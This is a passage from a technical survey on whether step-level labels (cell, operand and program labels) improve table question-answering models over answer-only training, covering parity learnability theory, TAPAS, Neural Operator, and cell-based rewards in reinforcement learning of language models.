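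If the error rate of each step is measured with all earlier steps correct, the sum of these rates is an upper bound on the error rate of the final answer. For example, if a program generator picks the wrong column in 2% of questions, the wrong rows in 3% and the wrong operator in 1%, at most 6% of its answers will be wrong. The bound is useful because the final step is easy once the earlier steps are correct. A network that does not use its intermediate outputs still has to solve the whole problem in the final step, so making those outputs accurate does not reduce its error there. When the final step does depend on them, a mistake in a labelled step can make the answer wrong.

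Some designs fall between the two. In Neural Enquirer, the last executor receives the question and every cell directly, so it could find the right column without the earlier executors. But it scores each cell separately, so it depends on their results for information about the rest of the cell's row. The column labels also don't specify what an executor does with the column it reads. A language model that reasons in words is even less constrained, because it can use the question as well as its own steps. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), which classifies kinds of process supervision, notes that nobody can verify that such reasoning was causally necessary for the final answer.

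### Tasks that gradient descent cannot learn from answers

For some tasks, theorists have proved that a network can learn with step labels but not without them. The standard case is parity. The input is a string of d bits, and the answer is whether a hidden subset of k of them contains an odd or even number of ones. For example, if the string is 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 and the hidden subset is positions 1, 4, 6 and 7, those positions hold 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is odd. The network isn't told which positions are in the subset and has to infer them from examples.

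In this task, any two different subsets give the same answer on exactly half of all possible strings. A guess that includes 31 of the 32 correct positions therefore does no better than a random guess, so a loss on final answers has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, build on an earlier theorem that puts a number on this. Average the squared error over all possible strings and take its gradient for each possible hidden subset. The theorem limits how much these gradients differ from one another:

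average squared distance from the mean gradient ≤ F² / (number of possible subsets)

F measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. With 64 bits and a hidden subset of 32, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 possible subsets. The part of the gradient that depends on the right subset is typically no larger than about a billionth of F, so even very slight noise can hide it.

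Step labels divide the problem into pairs. In the example, the first label gives the parity of positions 1 and 4 (even), the second gives that of positions 6 and 7 (odd), and the last combines the two (odd). If the values are written as +1 and −1, each label is the product of its two inputs, so multiplying the label by both inputs always gives +1. For a wrong pair of inputs, the result is +1 only about half the time. Summed over 10,000 examples, the results total 10,000 for the right pair and typically fall within a few hundred of zero for a wrong one. A string of 64 bits has only 2,016 pairs, so the right one is easy to identify.

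Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can find all the right pairs in a single gradient update, using a number of examples that grows slightly faster than d². During training, the network receives the true values of all earlier steps (teacher forcing), but at test time it has to generate the steps itself. The design suits the task closely, because a fixed part of the network already computes the parity of two inputs, and training only has to determine which two inputs each step uses.

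Wies and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time. The number of training updates grows polynomially with d when the steps are labelled, but exponentially when only the answers are. In their analysis, the difficulty of a step grows exponentially with the number of values it depends on. Each labelled step depends on two values, whereas an answer learned without step labels depends on d/2.

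Wies and colleagues extended the positive result to every function computable in polynomial time. Any such function can be written as a circuit of simple logic gates, and the labels give the output of every gate. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned by any efficient algorithm from inputs and answers alone. The annotator must already know a circuit for the task and label every gate. They left open whether a small, fixed number of labels could give a similar advantage.

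#### What the impossibility results assume

The parity results show a limit of a family of training methods, not of the information in the final answers. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, with one unknown per bit for whether that bit is in the subset. As Kim and Suzuki point out, Gaussian elimination solves such equations with a number of examples proportional to d, the number of bits. For 64 bits, a little more than 64 random examples are usually enough. Gradient descent fails because it uses only an average over examples and cannot combine individual equations.

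The proofs also assume that the gradient contains some error, which may take whatever form is worst for the learner. Wies and colleagues note that their negative result covers only full gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can learn parity efficiently from a specially constructed starting point. The exponential gap in Kim and Suzuki's theorem requires an exponentially large training set. They proved a smaller gap for training sets of polynomial size, where different subsets agree slightly more or less than half the time by chance, so the gradient contains a little information about the correct one.

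Ordinary training runs nevertheless fail in the way the theory predicts. Wies and colleagues trained a transformer the size of BERT on parity problems of 8 to 256 bits. With step labels it learned the 32-bit problem easily. Without them it had learned nothing after more than 2 million updates. Kim and Suzuki compared four ways of training a small transformer on 64-bit strings with a hidden subset of 32:

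| Training | Earlier steps the network sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Its own | No better than chance |
| Step labels | Its own | Loss on the steps falls, but answers stay at chance |
| Step labels | The true ones | Solves the task |
| Step labels, plus a filter that blocks later steps until earlier ones are informative | Its own | Solves the task |

The second run shows that labels on the path to the answer are not always enough. The network reduced its average step loss considerably, but it cannot get the last step right until every level below it works. Errors in early steps also spread to later ones during training. A falling step loss can therefore be a poor guide to answer accuracy. *CoT Information* (2025) builds this distinction into its theory of learning from written steps, in which training minimises a loss that includes the steps, while the test counts only wrong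 answers.

Table questions are usually much easier to learn by gradient descent than parity. A query with one wrong filter often returns the right answer, so training can reward a nearly correct program. Neural Enquirer answered 60.5% of nested questions correctly without any step labels, far more than it could have by guessing. The parity results describe the worst case, and table questions get closer to it as they require more steps that are useless without one another.

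### How many examples the labels save

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives theoretical results on how much data a learner needs if it has unlimited computing power. In its setting, an unknown rule adds one symbol at a time to a string, and the last of T symbols is the answer. When the training examples show all T symbols, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy does not grow with T. When they show only the last symbol, the number may stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the family of possible rules.

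In the worst case, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the length of the chain, so a chain ten times as long needs up to about ten times as many examples. This increase is far smaller than the exponential gap for parity. The result assumes that one rule generates every step, that some rule in the family of candidate rules fits the data perfectly, and that the family is not too rich (it has a finite VC dimension).

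Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reached a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning. They studied a fixed collection of recorded attempts, each of which lists the situations the model was in and the actions it took. Under process supervision, every action has a score. Under outcome supervision, only the total score of the attempt is known. Their method fits a score to each action so that the scores in an attempt add up to its total. It then passes the fitted scores to an ordinary algorithm that expects step rewards. The resulting error in estimating how well a policy (a way of choosing actions) performs is at most a constant times

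H^(3/2) · √(C · ln(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts, |R| is the number of candidate scoring rules, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all situation-action pairs, of a pair's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the data.

Jia and colleagues proved that errors in the fitted scores, such as one step scored too high and the next too low, cannot cancel out on a large scale when many attempts pass through the same situation and then continue differently. An error before that point would have to cancel against many different continuations. They conclude that outcome supervision needs no more data than process supervision, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps, H. Those factors can still be large, since at a fixed accuracy the bound on the number of attempts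 grows with H³, which is 125 for five steps.

The result from Jia and colleagues does not contradict the parity results, because it concerns the number of examples needed, while the parity results concern the number of gradient updates. Gaussian elimination can learn parity from few examples, but gradient descent cannot make use of them. Jia and colleagues attribute any remaining practical advantage of process supervision to the algorithms.

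The two settings also give the learner different information. In the parity problem without step labels, the learner sees only the input and the answer. In Jia and colleagues' setting, it sees every action in each recorded attempt and lacks only the scores of individual actions. In table question answering, their outcome data would be like a set of complete queries, each marked right or wrong, whereas WikiTableQuestions provides questions and answers but no queries.

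#### What coverage requires

The coverage condition is much easier to meet in some tasks than in others. Suppose a task has ten choices between two options, the data comes from random choices, and the policy always picks the first option. If the situation includes only the step number, the policy picks the first option twice as often as it appears in the data, so C is 2. If the situation also includes all earlier choices, the policy's last action completes one specific sequence of ten choices, which has a probability of 1/1,024 in the data, so C is 1,024.

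Programs for table questions resemble the second case. Whether a sum is right depends on the column and rows the model chose earlier, so the situation has to include those choices. Jia and colleagues make the same point about language models that write one token at a time. The last situation contains the whole text, so the coverage condition applies to complete outputs. The theorem therefore applies only if the recorded attempts include complete, correct queries like the ones the model should learn to write.

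The theorem also measures success by total reward, and on the Ana and Ben question the sum of assists earns the same reward as the sum of goals. Labels for the correct program show which sum is right, which no method of dividing up the outcome reward can do from that question alone.

Outcome rewards can be far less informative than step rewards when a model has to gather its own data by trying things out. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two kinds of feedback are almost equivalent in this setting too, provided that a similar coverage condition holds. But they also constructed a two-step problem in which the reward depends on d unknown numbers. With step rewards, an algorithm needs a number of attempts that grows roughly with d². With only the total reward, every algorithm needs a number that grows exponentially with d, however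 much it computes. The construction is artificial, but it shows that outcome rewards are not always nearly as good as step rewards.

### Learning the steps from easy questions

Writing out steps can help a network even when nobody labels them, because it gives the network more computation. A transformer of fixed depth can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass, but it can write out an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there. In *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025), a one-layer transformer learns to compute the parity of a whole string by gradient descent when it trains on the true steps. A transformer trained only on an easier task, which amounts to checking whether the first and last letters of a string match, can also solve parity without further training if it is applied repeatedly to its own results.

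*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) proves that reinforcement learning can teach a transformer useful intermediate steps by rewarding only final answers. The model receives the links of two separate chains in mixed order, along with a starting point, and must find the end of the chain containing that point. This is similar to finding the head of a company from a table of employees and their managers. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every case in one pass, but a one-layer transformer can solve the task by writing down one link after another.

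The reward is 1 for the right endpoint and 0 otherwise. Training taught the model to follow the chain directly, one link at a time, even though it could have earned the same reward by wandering back and forth until it reached the end. This happened only if enough training examples started near the end of a chain, and the model then also solved longer examples than it had trained on. Without enough of these easy examples, its behaviour barely changed even after an exponentially long time. The proof covers a simplified transformer that starts with a small amount of skill, but experiments with Qwen language models on mathematics problems agreed with it.

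Easy examples work in this task because every step is the same operation, so a model that has learned to follow the last link can use the same weights to follow the one before it. Neural Enquirer also trained on a mixture of easy and hard questions, but its executors do not share weights, so what the last three learned from easy questions could not carry over to the first two. That may be why its accuracy on nested questions stayed below 65% without step labels, even with 100,000 examples.

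## What labels for cells and operands add on real tables

Yin and colleagues generated both their Olympic tables and the questions about them. Cho and colleagues tested step labels on real tables of baseball statistics, using their own network, Neural Operator. They trained it with and without a loss on the operands, so the difference between the two runs measures what the operand labels add.

### Labels for cells instead of queries

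Cho and colleagues marked cells as labels instead of using SQL queries as WikiSQL does, partly because marking cells takes no knowledge of SQL and partly because cells cover questions that WikiSQL's queries cannot. One of their examples asks for the total of a player's second bases, third bases and home runs. The answer adds numbers from three columns, but a WikiSQL query returns only one column. Full SQL can add columns, so this limit comes from WikiSQL's query format.

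A set of cells contains less information than a query because it shows which cells to use but not why. If an annotator marks the goals of Ana and Ben, the label does not show whether the question refers to them by name or as the players who scored fewer than five goals. The network has to learn that from other questions. The label also doesn't specify the operator, but the answer usually determines it once the operands are known. For example, of the operations available to Neural Operator, only a sum turns 3 and 4 into 7.

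### From cell scores to an answer

Neural Operator reads the question in four rounds. In each round it picks a column, then a word of comparison such as "greater", then a value such as 0.547, and each choice informs the next. A recurrent network keeps a vector for every row and updates it after each round, to record whether the row meets the conditions so far. At the end, each row gets a score p between 0 and 1, and each column has an attention weight a. The score of the cell in row j and column k is their product:

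C(j, k) = p(j) · a(k)

At test time, Neural Operator keeps the cells that score above 0.5. Its column weights add up to one, so only one column can have a weight above 0.5, and all the selected cells must come from that column. It therefore cannot select the operands for the question about second bases, third bases and home runs, even though such questions were one reason for labelling cells.

During training, the network uses soft versions of the operators, whose results change smoothly with the cell scores. The soft count is the sum of the scores. The soft sum multiplies each cell's value by its score and adds the products, and the soft maximum is the largest of these products. The predicted answer is the average of the operators' results, weighted by the probability the network assigns to each operator.

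Suppose Ana's and Ben's rows score 0.9 and Cleo's scores 0.1, and the column weights are 0.9 for Goals and 0.1 for Assists. Ana's and Ben's goals then score 0.81 each, while their assists and Cleo's goals score 0.09 each. The soft sum is 6.93 and the soft maximum is 3.24. If the network gives the sum a probability of 0.8 and the maximum 0.2, it predicts 6.19. At test time it would keep only the cells containing 3 and 4, apply an exact sum and return 7.

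The training objective adds two losses with equal weight:

- L_cell = −Σ [I · ln C + (1 − I) · ln(1 − C)], over all cells, where I is 1 for a labelled operand and 0 for any other cell
- L_ans = ln (y′ − y)², where y′ is the predicted answer and y the correct one

L_cell uses the cell labels to supervise a step toward the answer, but it does not supervise the operator, which the network has to learn through L_ans.

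The logarithm in L_ans gives it a slope of 2/(y′ − y) with respect to the predicted answer, so an answer that is off by 100 produces a gradient one hundredth as large as an answer that is off by 1. The gradient is therefore smallest when the prediction is furthest from the truth, as it often is early in training. Without L_cell, the network learns only from this loss, so the comparison may overstate how much operand labels would add to a better answer loss, such as the one in TAPAS, whose slope stays constant for large errors.

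### The baseball experiment

For the MLB (Major League Baseball) dataset, Cho and colleagues collected 21 question templates from baseball experts and applied them to player statistics from the league's website. Paraphrasing turned these into about 36,000 questions on 2,000 tables. The researchers used 16,000 for training and 10,000 each for development and testing.

They also added the operand loss to Neural Enquirer and compared both networks with two systems that learn only from answers: Pasupat and Liang's parser and Neural Programmer, an earlier network that applies operations to several cells. In the table below, cell precision is the share of selected cells that are correct, and cell recall is the share of correct cells that the model selects.

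| Model | Labels | Cell precision | Cell recall | Operand accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Operator | Answers | 83.4% | 80.0% | 34.8% | 54.6% |
| Neural Operator | Answers and operands | 92.9% | 94.1% | 72.3% | 80.3% |
| Neural Enquirer | Answers | 62.7% | 6.4% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Neural Enquirer | Answers and operands | 94.5% | 9.6% | 19.9% | 22.3% |
| Neural Programmer | Answers | 22.8% | 29.6% | 22.9% | 32.4% |
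| Pasupat and Liang's parser | Answers | 51.3% | 60.1% | 58.4% | 64.4% |

The operand loss raised Neural Operator's operand accuracy by 37.5 percentage points and its answer accuracy by 25.7 points. Cho and colleagues report these as relative gains of 107.8% and 47.1%. Neural Enquirer, which cannot add numbers with or without the labels, had larger relative gains of 139.8% and 67.7%, but its scores started so low that these amount to only 11.6 and 9.0 points.

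Operand accuracy more than doubled for Neural Operator, while cell recall rose by only 14.1 points. A modest gain in recall can produce a much larger gain in operand accuracy because one missing cell makes the whole set of operands wrong. If a question has five operands and the model finds each independently with a probability of 0.80, it finds all five 33% of the time. Raising that probability to 0.941 increases the rate to 74%.

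The table also gives a minimum for the share of correct answers that were lucky. Without the operand loss, Neural Operator answered 54.6% of questions correctly but selected the right cells for only 34.8%, so at least 36% of its correct answers came from a wrong set of cells. With the operand loss, the minimum falls to 10%. Some of these answers depend less on luck than others, because an extra cell containing zero does not change a sum and an extra small number does not change a maximum.

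This share can also be kept low without labels. The minimum is 9% for Pasupat and Liang's parser, which learned from answers alone. Its grammar may rule out many of the odd selections that a neural network can make.

The experiment shows a large benefit from operand labels, but under favourable conditions. Its 36,000 questions come from 21 templates, or about 1,700 questions per template. If the same templates appear in training and testing, as they presumably do, the network needs to learn only 21 ways of choosing cells, plus the paraphrases. Questions that people write themselves vary far more. Cho and colleagues also report a single score for each setting, without its variation between training runs, although gains this large are unlikely to come from chance.

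### WikiOps and the altered tables

WikiOps is WikiSQL with operand labels that Cho and colleagues derived from its queries. Neural Operator answered 59.5% of the WikiOps test questions correctly, compared with 52.0% for Neural Programmer and 3.4% for Neural Enquirer. Seq2SQL, which Zhong and colleagues trained on full queries, scored 59.4% on the original WikiSQL.

These figures don't isolate the labels' contribution, because the models differ in architecture as well as in training. According to Cho and colleagues, Neural Programmer supports only three operations (maximum, minimum and count), so it would have trouble with sums and averages whatever labels it was trained on. There is also no run of Neural Operator on WikiOps without the operand loss. The later parser by Min and colleagues reached 83.9% on WikiSQL when trained on answers alone, so the choice of model can matter much more than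 these labels.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the models would still answer correctly after small changes to the baseball data. Many correct answers were zero, which a model could guess because zeros were common. In 12% of the test questions, they made zeros rarer by changing table values that did not affect the answer. In a separate test, they changed the operation in 70% of the questions, for example from a maximum to a sum, and updated the answers to match.

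| Model | Original accuracy | After changing values | After changing operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Operator | 80.3% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| Pasupat and Liang's parser | 64.4% | 62.6% | 64.2% |
| Neural Programmer | 32.4% | 31.2% | 32.0% |

In relative terms, changing the values cut accuracy by 0.25% for Neural Operator, 2.8% for the parser and 3.7% for Neural Programmer. These falls look small because most of the questions were unchanged. If the scores cover the whole test set, the net loss was about 15% of the altered questions for the parser, 10% for Neural Programmer and under 2% for Neural Operator. The models differ little on the test of operations.

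The tests on altered tables again omit Neural Operator without the operand loss. That version was the obvious one to test, because at least a third of its correct answers came from wrong sets of cells. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether Neural Operator's stability comes from the labels, the architecture or both.

The alterations were also mild. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, measured which words a network relied on and found that it often ignored important ones. They then reworded the questions to exploit this, and their strongest attacks cut the accuracy of a table question-answering model from 33.5% to 3.3%. Nobody has reported how Neural Operator performs under such attacks.

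### TAPAS and the labels inside answers

Herzig and colleagues showed with TAPAS that a model can learn to select cells well without operand labels. Before giving it any questions, they trained it to fill in hidden words in 6.2 million Wikipedia tables and 21.3 million snippets of accompanying text. This teaches a model a lot about how headers, cells and descriptions relate.

Herzig and colleagues then trained TAPAS on questions and answers, with a loss that depends on what the answer looks like:

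- **The answer is text in the table.** For "Who scored the most goals?", the answer is Cleo, so training treats the cell containing "Cleo" as the correct selection. The loss penalises the wrong column, the wrong cells within the column and any operator other than "none".
- **The answer is a number that is not in the table.** The total number of goals is 14, which appears nowhere. TAPAS computes a soft count, sum and average, weights them by its operator probabilities and compares the result with 14. A further term, −ln(1 − p(none)), penalises it for using no operator.
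- **The answer is a number that is also in the table.** TAPAS chooses between the two losses above. If its probability for "none" reaches a threshold, it trains as if the answer were a lookup, and otherwise as if it were a computation.

The question about Ana and Ben is of the last kind, because Cleo also scored 7 goals. Herzig and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.61 for WikiSQL. At that threshold, a model that gave "none" a probability of 0.7 would train on Cleo's goals as the correct cell. Training would then directly reinforce a spurious program, which a label for the operands would prevent.

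For lookups, however, the cell labels can usually be recovered from the answer. About 58,000 of the 81,000 WikiOps questions ask for cells to be returned as they are, and TAPAS can label most of these by searching the table for the answer. It therefore gets step labels for much of its training data, even though that data contains only answers.

To measure what the remaining labels would add, Herzig and colleagues trained TAPAS with the correct cells and operators from WikiSQL's queries. Median test accuracy over five runs rose 2.8 points, from 83.6% to 86.4%. They used their own reference answers because WikiSQL's official script gets about 2% of answers wrong. In one case, it read a crowd of 12,500 as 12 because the table stored the number as text. The gain is the same with the official script, from 82.4% to 85.2%.

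#### Why the gain was so much smaller

Operand labels added 25.7 points to Neural Operator, while labels for cells and operators added 2.8 to TAPAS. Pre-training may explain much of the difference, since a model that already connects "goals" with the Goals column has less to learn from a label. Removing the pre-training on tables lowered TAPAS's score by 3.9 points on the WikiSQL development set and 11.1 on the WikiTableQuestions one. In those runs, Herzig and colleagues used a shorter pre-training than in their main results, and the version without table pre-training still started from BERT, which had learned from ordinary text.

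WikiSQL's questions are another likely reason. Only 17% of the development questions use a count, sum or average, and over 98% of the questions with each of these operators apply it to one cell or none. The sum of a single cell is that cell's value, so TAPAS can answer many of these questions with a lookup. Labels for operands matter most when a question has several operands, which is rare in WikiSQL but common in the baseball questions.

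Testing whether pre-training makes step labels less useful requires training the same model with and without step labels, both with and without pre-training. Herzig and colleagues did not train a model with step labels but without table pre-training. Their results are consistent with pre-training providing some of the same benefit as step labels, but do not establish it.

In a manual check of 200 TAPAS predictions on WikiTableQuestions, where lookups are less dominant, 96% of the correct answers that used an operator also used the right cells. There were probably fewer than a hundred such answers, since TAPAS gets fewer than half of the questions right. Even so, this is far better than Neural Operator without operand labels, which used the right cells for at most 64% of its correct answers. The two figures come from different questions, but they suggest that a pre-trained model is less prone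 to lucky answers.

TAPAS did better on WikiTableQuestions when it first trained on questions and answers from another dataset. Its test accuracy rose from 42.6% to 48.7% with WikiSQL and to 48.8% with SQA, whose simpler questions were made by crowd workers who broke up complicated ones from WikiTableQuestions. SQA's answers are a kind of label for the steps of those complicated questions, but they helped hardly more than the answers to WikiSQL's unrelated questions.

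### Cell labels for language models

Current language models were trained on far more text and tables than TAPAS was. If pre-training replaces step labels, the labels should add little to the stronger models. *Table-R1* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this, though that was not the study's purpose. The researchers took a training set of nearly 20,000 table questions with written reasoning and added the relevant region of the table, listed as columns and rows. The language model DeepSeek-R1 proposed the regions and people checked them. The researchers compared models fine-tuned with and without the regions.

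| Base model | WikiTableQuestions, without regions | With regions | WikiSQL, without regions | With regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen 7B | 36.05% | 46.71% | 37.20% | 57.35% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 36.05% | 47.88% | 36.14% | 58.86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.84% | 61.03% | 39.00% | 62.92% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.50% | 51.57% | 61.46% | 61.55% |
| TeleChat2 7B | 63.37% | 63.52% | 65.58% | 64.93% |
| Qwen2 7B | 64.16% | 57.55% | 46.50% | 64.42% |
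| Qwen3 8B | 73.02% | 69.06% | 71.14% | 69.57% |

When a model scored below 50% without the regions, adding them raised its score by more than 10 points. When it scored above 55% without them, the change was between −6.6 and +0.2 points. One would expect this pattern if labels mainly help models that cannot yet find the right cells.

There are other possible explanations. A low score leaves more room for improvement, and some of the weak models may have lost points for badly formatted answers. The region labels also made the responses longer, which may have helped by itself. For Qwen3 8B, the average response on WikiTableQuestions grew from 313 to 1,028 tokens.

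Strong models did benefit on questions similar to the training questions. On TableBench, a benchmark whose four question formats match the training data, the regions raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by 7 to 15 points, depending on the format. The labels may therefore have taught a way of answering that suited TableBench but did not carry over to other tables.

#### Rewards for finding the right cells

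Other recent work adds the cells to the reward in reinforcement learning. Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Table*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to tag the cells that it used in its reasoning. Leaving out an optional term for format, the reward is

R = R_answer · (1 + 0.2 · R_cells)

R_answer is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. R_cells is the number of cells in both the tagged and reference sets, divided by the number in either. An attempt that adds Ana's and Ben's goals scores 1.2, one that adds their assists scores 1.0, and one with a wrong answer scores 0, even if it tags the right cells.

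Under GRPO, the effect of the extra 0.2 depends on the other attempts in the group. With rewards of 1.2, 1.0, 0 and 0, the advantages are about +1.17, +0.81, −0.99 and −0.99, so training still reinforces adding assists. If all four attempts return 7, two by adding goals and two by adding assists, the rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes adding assists less likely, whereas with an answer reward alone all four advantages would be zero. The cell reward therefore works best on questions the model already answers correctly.

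Wu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, with a weighted average of a region score and an answer score as the reward. The region score's weight starts at 0.3 and shrinks during training. They added a small penalty for attempts that are above the group's average on one score and below it on the other. An attempt that adds up assists would often get this penalty.

*InterTab* (2026) works with images of tables, and includes a reward for locating the relevant part of the table.

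| Work | Test | Accuracy without the cell reward | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | WikiTableQuestions | 80.35% | 80.95% |
| Lei and colleagues | TAT-QA (financial reports) | 79.62% | 79.47% |
| Lei and colleagues | HiTab | 81.38% | 81.60% |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | WikiTableQuestions | 73.15% | 73.87% |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | WikiSQL | 70.24% | 72.50% |
| *InterTab* | Average score on nine benchmarks | 70.30 | 73.17 |

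Most of these gains are under one point. Lei and colleagues write that the cell reward added about 0.6 points on both WikiTableQuestions and TAT-QA, but their results show a slight drop on TAT-QA. The WikiTableQuestions test set has 4,344 questions, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, as large as the gain. For Wu and colleagues, most of the improvement on both of their tests came from the penalty for mismatched scores. Without that penalty, the region reward lowered accuracy by 0.06 points on WikiTableQuestions and raised it by 0.59 on WikiSQL.

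Wu and colleagues' comparison probably understates the value of cell labels, because they had already fine-tuned their model on reasoning that named the relevant region. Even the run without a region reward had learned from such labels, so their figures mainly measure the benefit of also rewarding the regions after fine-tuning.

About three quarters of the larger gain in *InterTab* comes from three of the nine benchmarks, led by 9.15 points on FeTaQA, where the answers are whole sentences. On TabMWP, a set of math problems with small, simple tables, the model scored 97.46% without the reward and 96.35% with it. These tables have few cells to choose from, so a reward for finding the right ones has little to add.

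A cell reward can have large effects that answer accuracy does not measure. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the region reward and penalty together cut the average response on WikiSQL from 1,399 tokens to 251. *RSAT* (2026) trains small language models to cite cells for each step. Removing its reward for faithful citations raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer score (F1) from 0.619 to 0.635, but lowered its faithfulness score from 0.977 to 0.117.

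Finding the right cells can still be the hard part, especially when the table is an image. *MERIT* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by connecting two image encoders to the same language model and evaluating each on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. With a general-purpose encoder, the system answered 57.8% of the questions correctly, and 79.8% when the researchers supplied the relevant facts. With an encoder trained further on documents and tables, it answered 72.2% correctly without being given those facts. The extra training closed about two thirds of the gap, although none of it taught the encoder which cells a particular question needs.

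## How complete and how accurate the labels must be

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave step labels to every training question or to none, and they treated the labels as correct. A developer with a limited budget can instead label only some of the questions, label only part of each program, or let software produce the labels and accept some errors.

### Labels for some of the questions

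Ni, Yin and Neubig (2019), in *Merging Weak and Active Supervision for Semantic Parsing*, added a few program labels to a parser that otherwise learns from answers. The parser searches for programs that return the right answer, stores them and trains on them. Training stalls once the search stops finding new programs. In their method, WASSP, an annotator then supplies the correct programs for a small set of questions. Each annotated program replaces everything the parser had stored for that question, and training resumes.

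WikiSQL already has a program for every question, so Ni and colleagues could simulate the annotator by revealing some of them.

| Questions with a program label | Share of the training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 75.6% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 76.3% |
| 500 | 0.9% | 77.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 78.6% |
| 2,500 | 4.4% | 79.0% |
| 10,000 | 17.7% | 79.8% |
| 56,355 | 100% | 80.3% |

The full set of 56,355 labels improved the parser by 4.7 points. The first 1,000 labels provided 3.0 of those points, and 10,000 labels brought the parser within 0.5 points of the fully labelled version. At the 33.9 seconds per query that Shi and colleagues measured on WikiTableQuestions, writing 1,000 programs would take about nine and a half hours, and writing the full set would take about 530.

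Ni and colleagues also report a gain of 6.4 points over the best earlier parser trained on answers. Only 3.4 of those points came from the labels, and the other 3.0 came from extending the parser's grammar to cover more of WikiSQL's queries.

The choice of questions matters as much as their number. The results in the table come from labelling questions for which the parser had found no program with the right answer. When Ni and colleagues instead picked 1,000 questions at random, accuracy reached only 76.4%, about the same as with 100 well-chosen ones. Picking the questions on which the parser was least confident gave 77.0%. Confidence was a poor guide because the parser gave its program a probability above 0.9 for 84% of the training questions it got wrong. The best rule picked the failed questions on which the parser was least confident, and gave an accuracy of 79.0%.

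Labelling the questions the parser fails on works well because answer-only training has nothing to reinforce on them. One label can also help with many similar questions. After the parser was trained on the program for a question about "a year later than 2008", it correctly answered a test question about "a year later than 1989", for which it had previously selected the earlier years.

But this rule would never pick the question about Ana and Ben, because the sum of assists already returns 7. WASSP can correct such a spurious program only through what the parser learns from labels on other questions. Ni and colleagues measured only answer accuracy, so we don't know how large that effect is.

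Human annotators wrote up to 100 programs for WikiTableQuestions, which had none at the time. Ni and colleagues tried starting the parser with an empty store of programs and with one that a search guided by hand-written rules had already filled.

| Questions with a program label | Accuracy from an empty store | Accuracy from a filled store |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5% | 42.7% |
| 50 | 34.1% | 42.7% |
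| 100 | 37.7% | 43.2% |

Starting with an empty store, the parser learned to answer only questions that need a single operation. Adding 50 examples of longer programs quadrupled its accuracy, but they did not replace the hand-written rules. Once those rules had filled the store, 100 labels added only 0.5 points, which is within the usual variation between training runs of this parser.

### Labels for part of the program

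Ni and colleagues also tried a less complete label, the sketch, which lists a program's operations in order but leaves out the columns and values. For "Which country is the #1 gold medal winner?", the sketch is "find the row with the largest value, then read a cell from it." The parser discards any stored program that does not fit the sketch and searches only for programs that do. In the running example, the sketch "select rows, then sum" would rule out the lookup of Cleo's goals but not the sum of assists.

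| WikiSQL questions with a label | Accuracy with full programs | Accuracy with sketches |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.6% | 77.2% |
| 2,500 | 79.0% | 78.4% |
| 10,000 | 79.8% | 78.9% |
| 56,355 | 80.3% | 79.1% |

Sketches give only slightly lower accuracy than full programs, but labelling more questions also adds little accuracy, so sketches are less useful than they first appear. Sketches for 2,500 questions gave slightly lower accuracy than full programs for 1,000. At that scale, a sketch would need to take less than 40% as long to write as a program to be the better choice. Ni and colleagues expect sketches to be quicker to write, but did not time anyone writing them.

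HiTab's labels cover more of the program. They link phrases in the question to header cells, link quantities to data cells, and record the calculation, but they are not a program in the language the model has to write. Cheng and colleagues used the labels to filter candidate programs. For each question, they generated 15,000 random programs and kept those that returned the right answer, an average of 6.12. When they also required a program to match at least two of the three kinds of label, the average fell to 2.13. Requiring only two matches leaves some room for a missing or mistaken link.

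They then trained a program generator in three ways, each with and without the partial labels. The first used the summed loss over all the candidates. The second, REINFORCE, is a basic policy-gradient method that trains the model on its own current attempts. The third, MAPO, also trains it on stored earlier successes. With the partial labels, each match also added to a program's reward, as described earlier.

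| Model and training method | Test accuracy, answers only | Test accuracy, partial labels | Spurious rate, answers only | Spurious rate, partial labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program generator, summed loss | 36.7% | 45.1% | 22.7% | 10.3% |
| Program generator, REINFORCE | 38.4% | 39.7% | 39.3% | 23.9% |
| Program generator, MAPO | 40.7% | 44.3% | 19.0% | 10.7% |
| TAPAS | 38.9% | 40.1% | Not reported | Not reported |

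The spurious rate is the share of right answers that came from a wrong program. To measure it, Cheng and colleagues wrote correct programs for 150 development questions. The models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, so each rate is probably based on only 60 or 70 answers. A single drop could be partly due to chance, but the rate fell by about 40% or more in relative terms under all three methods.

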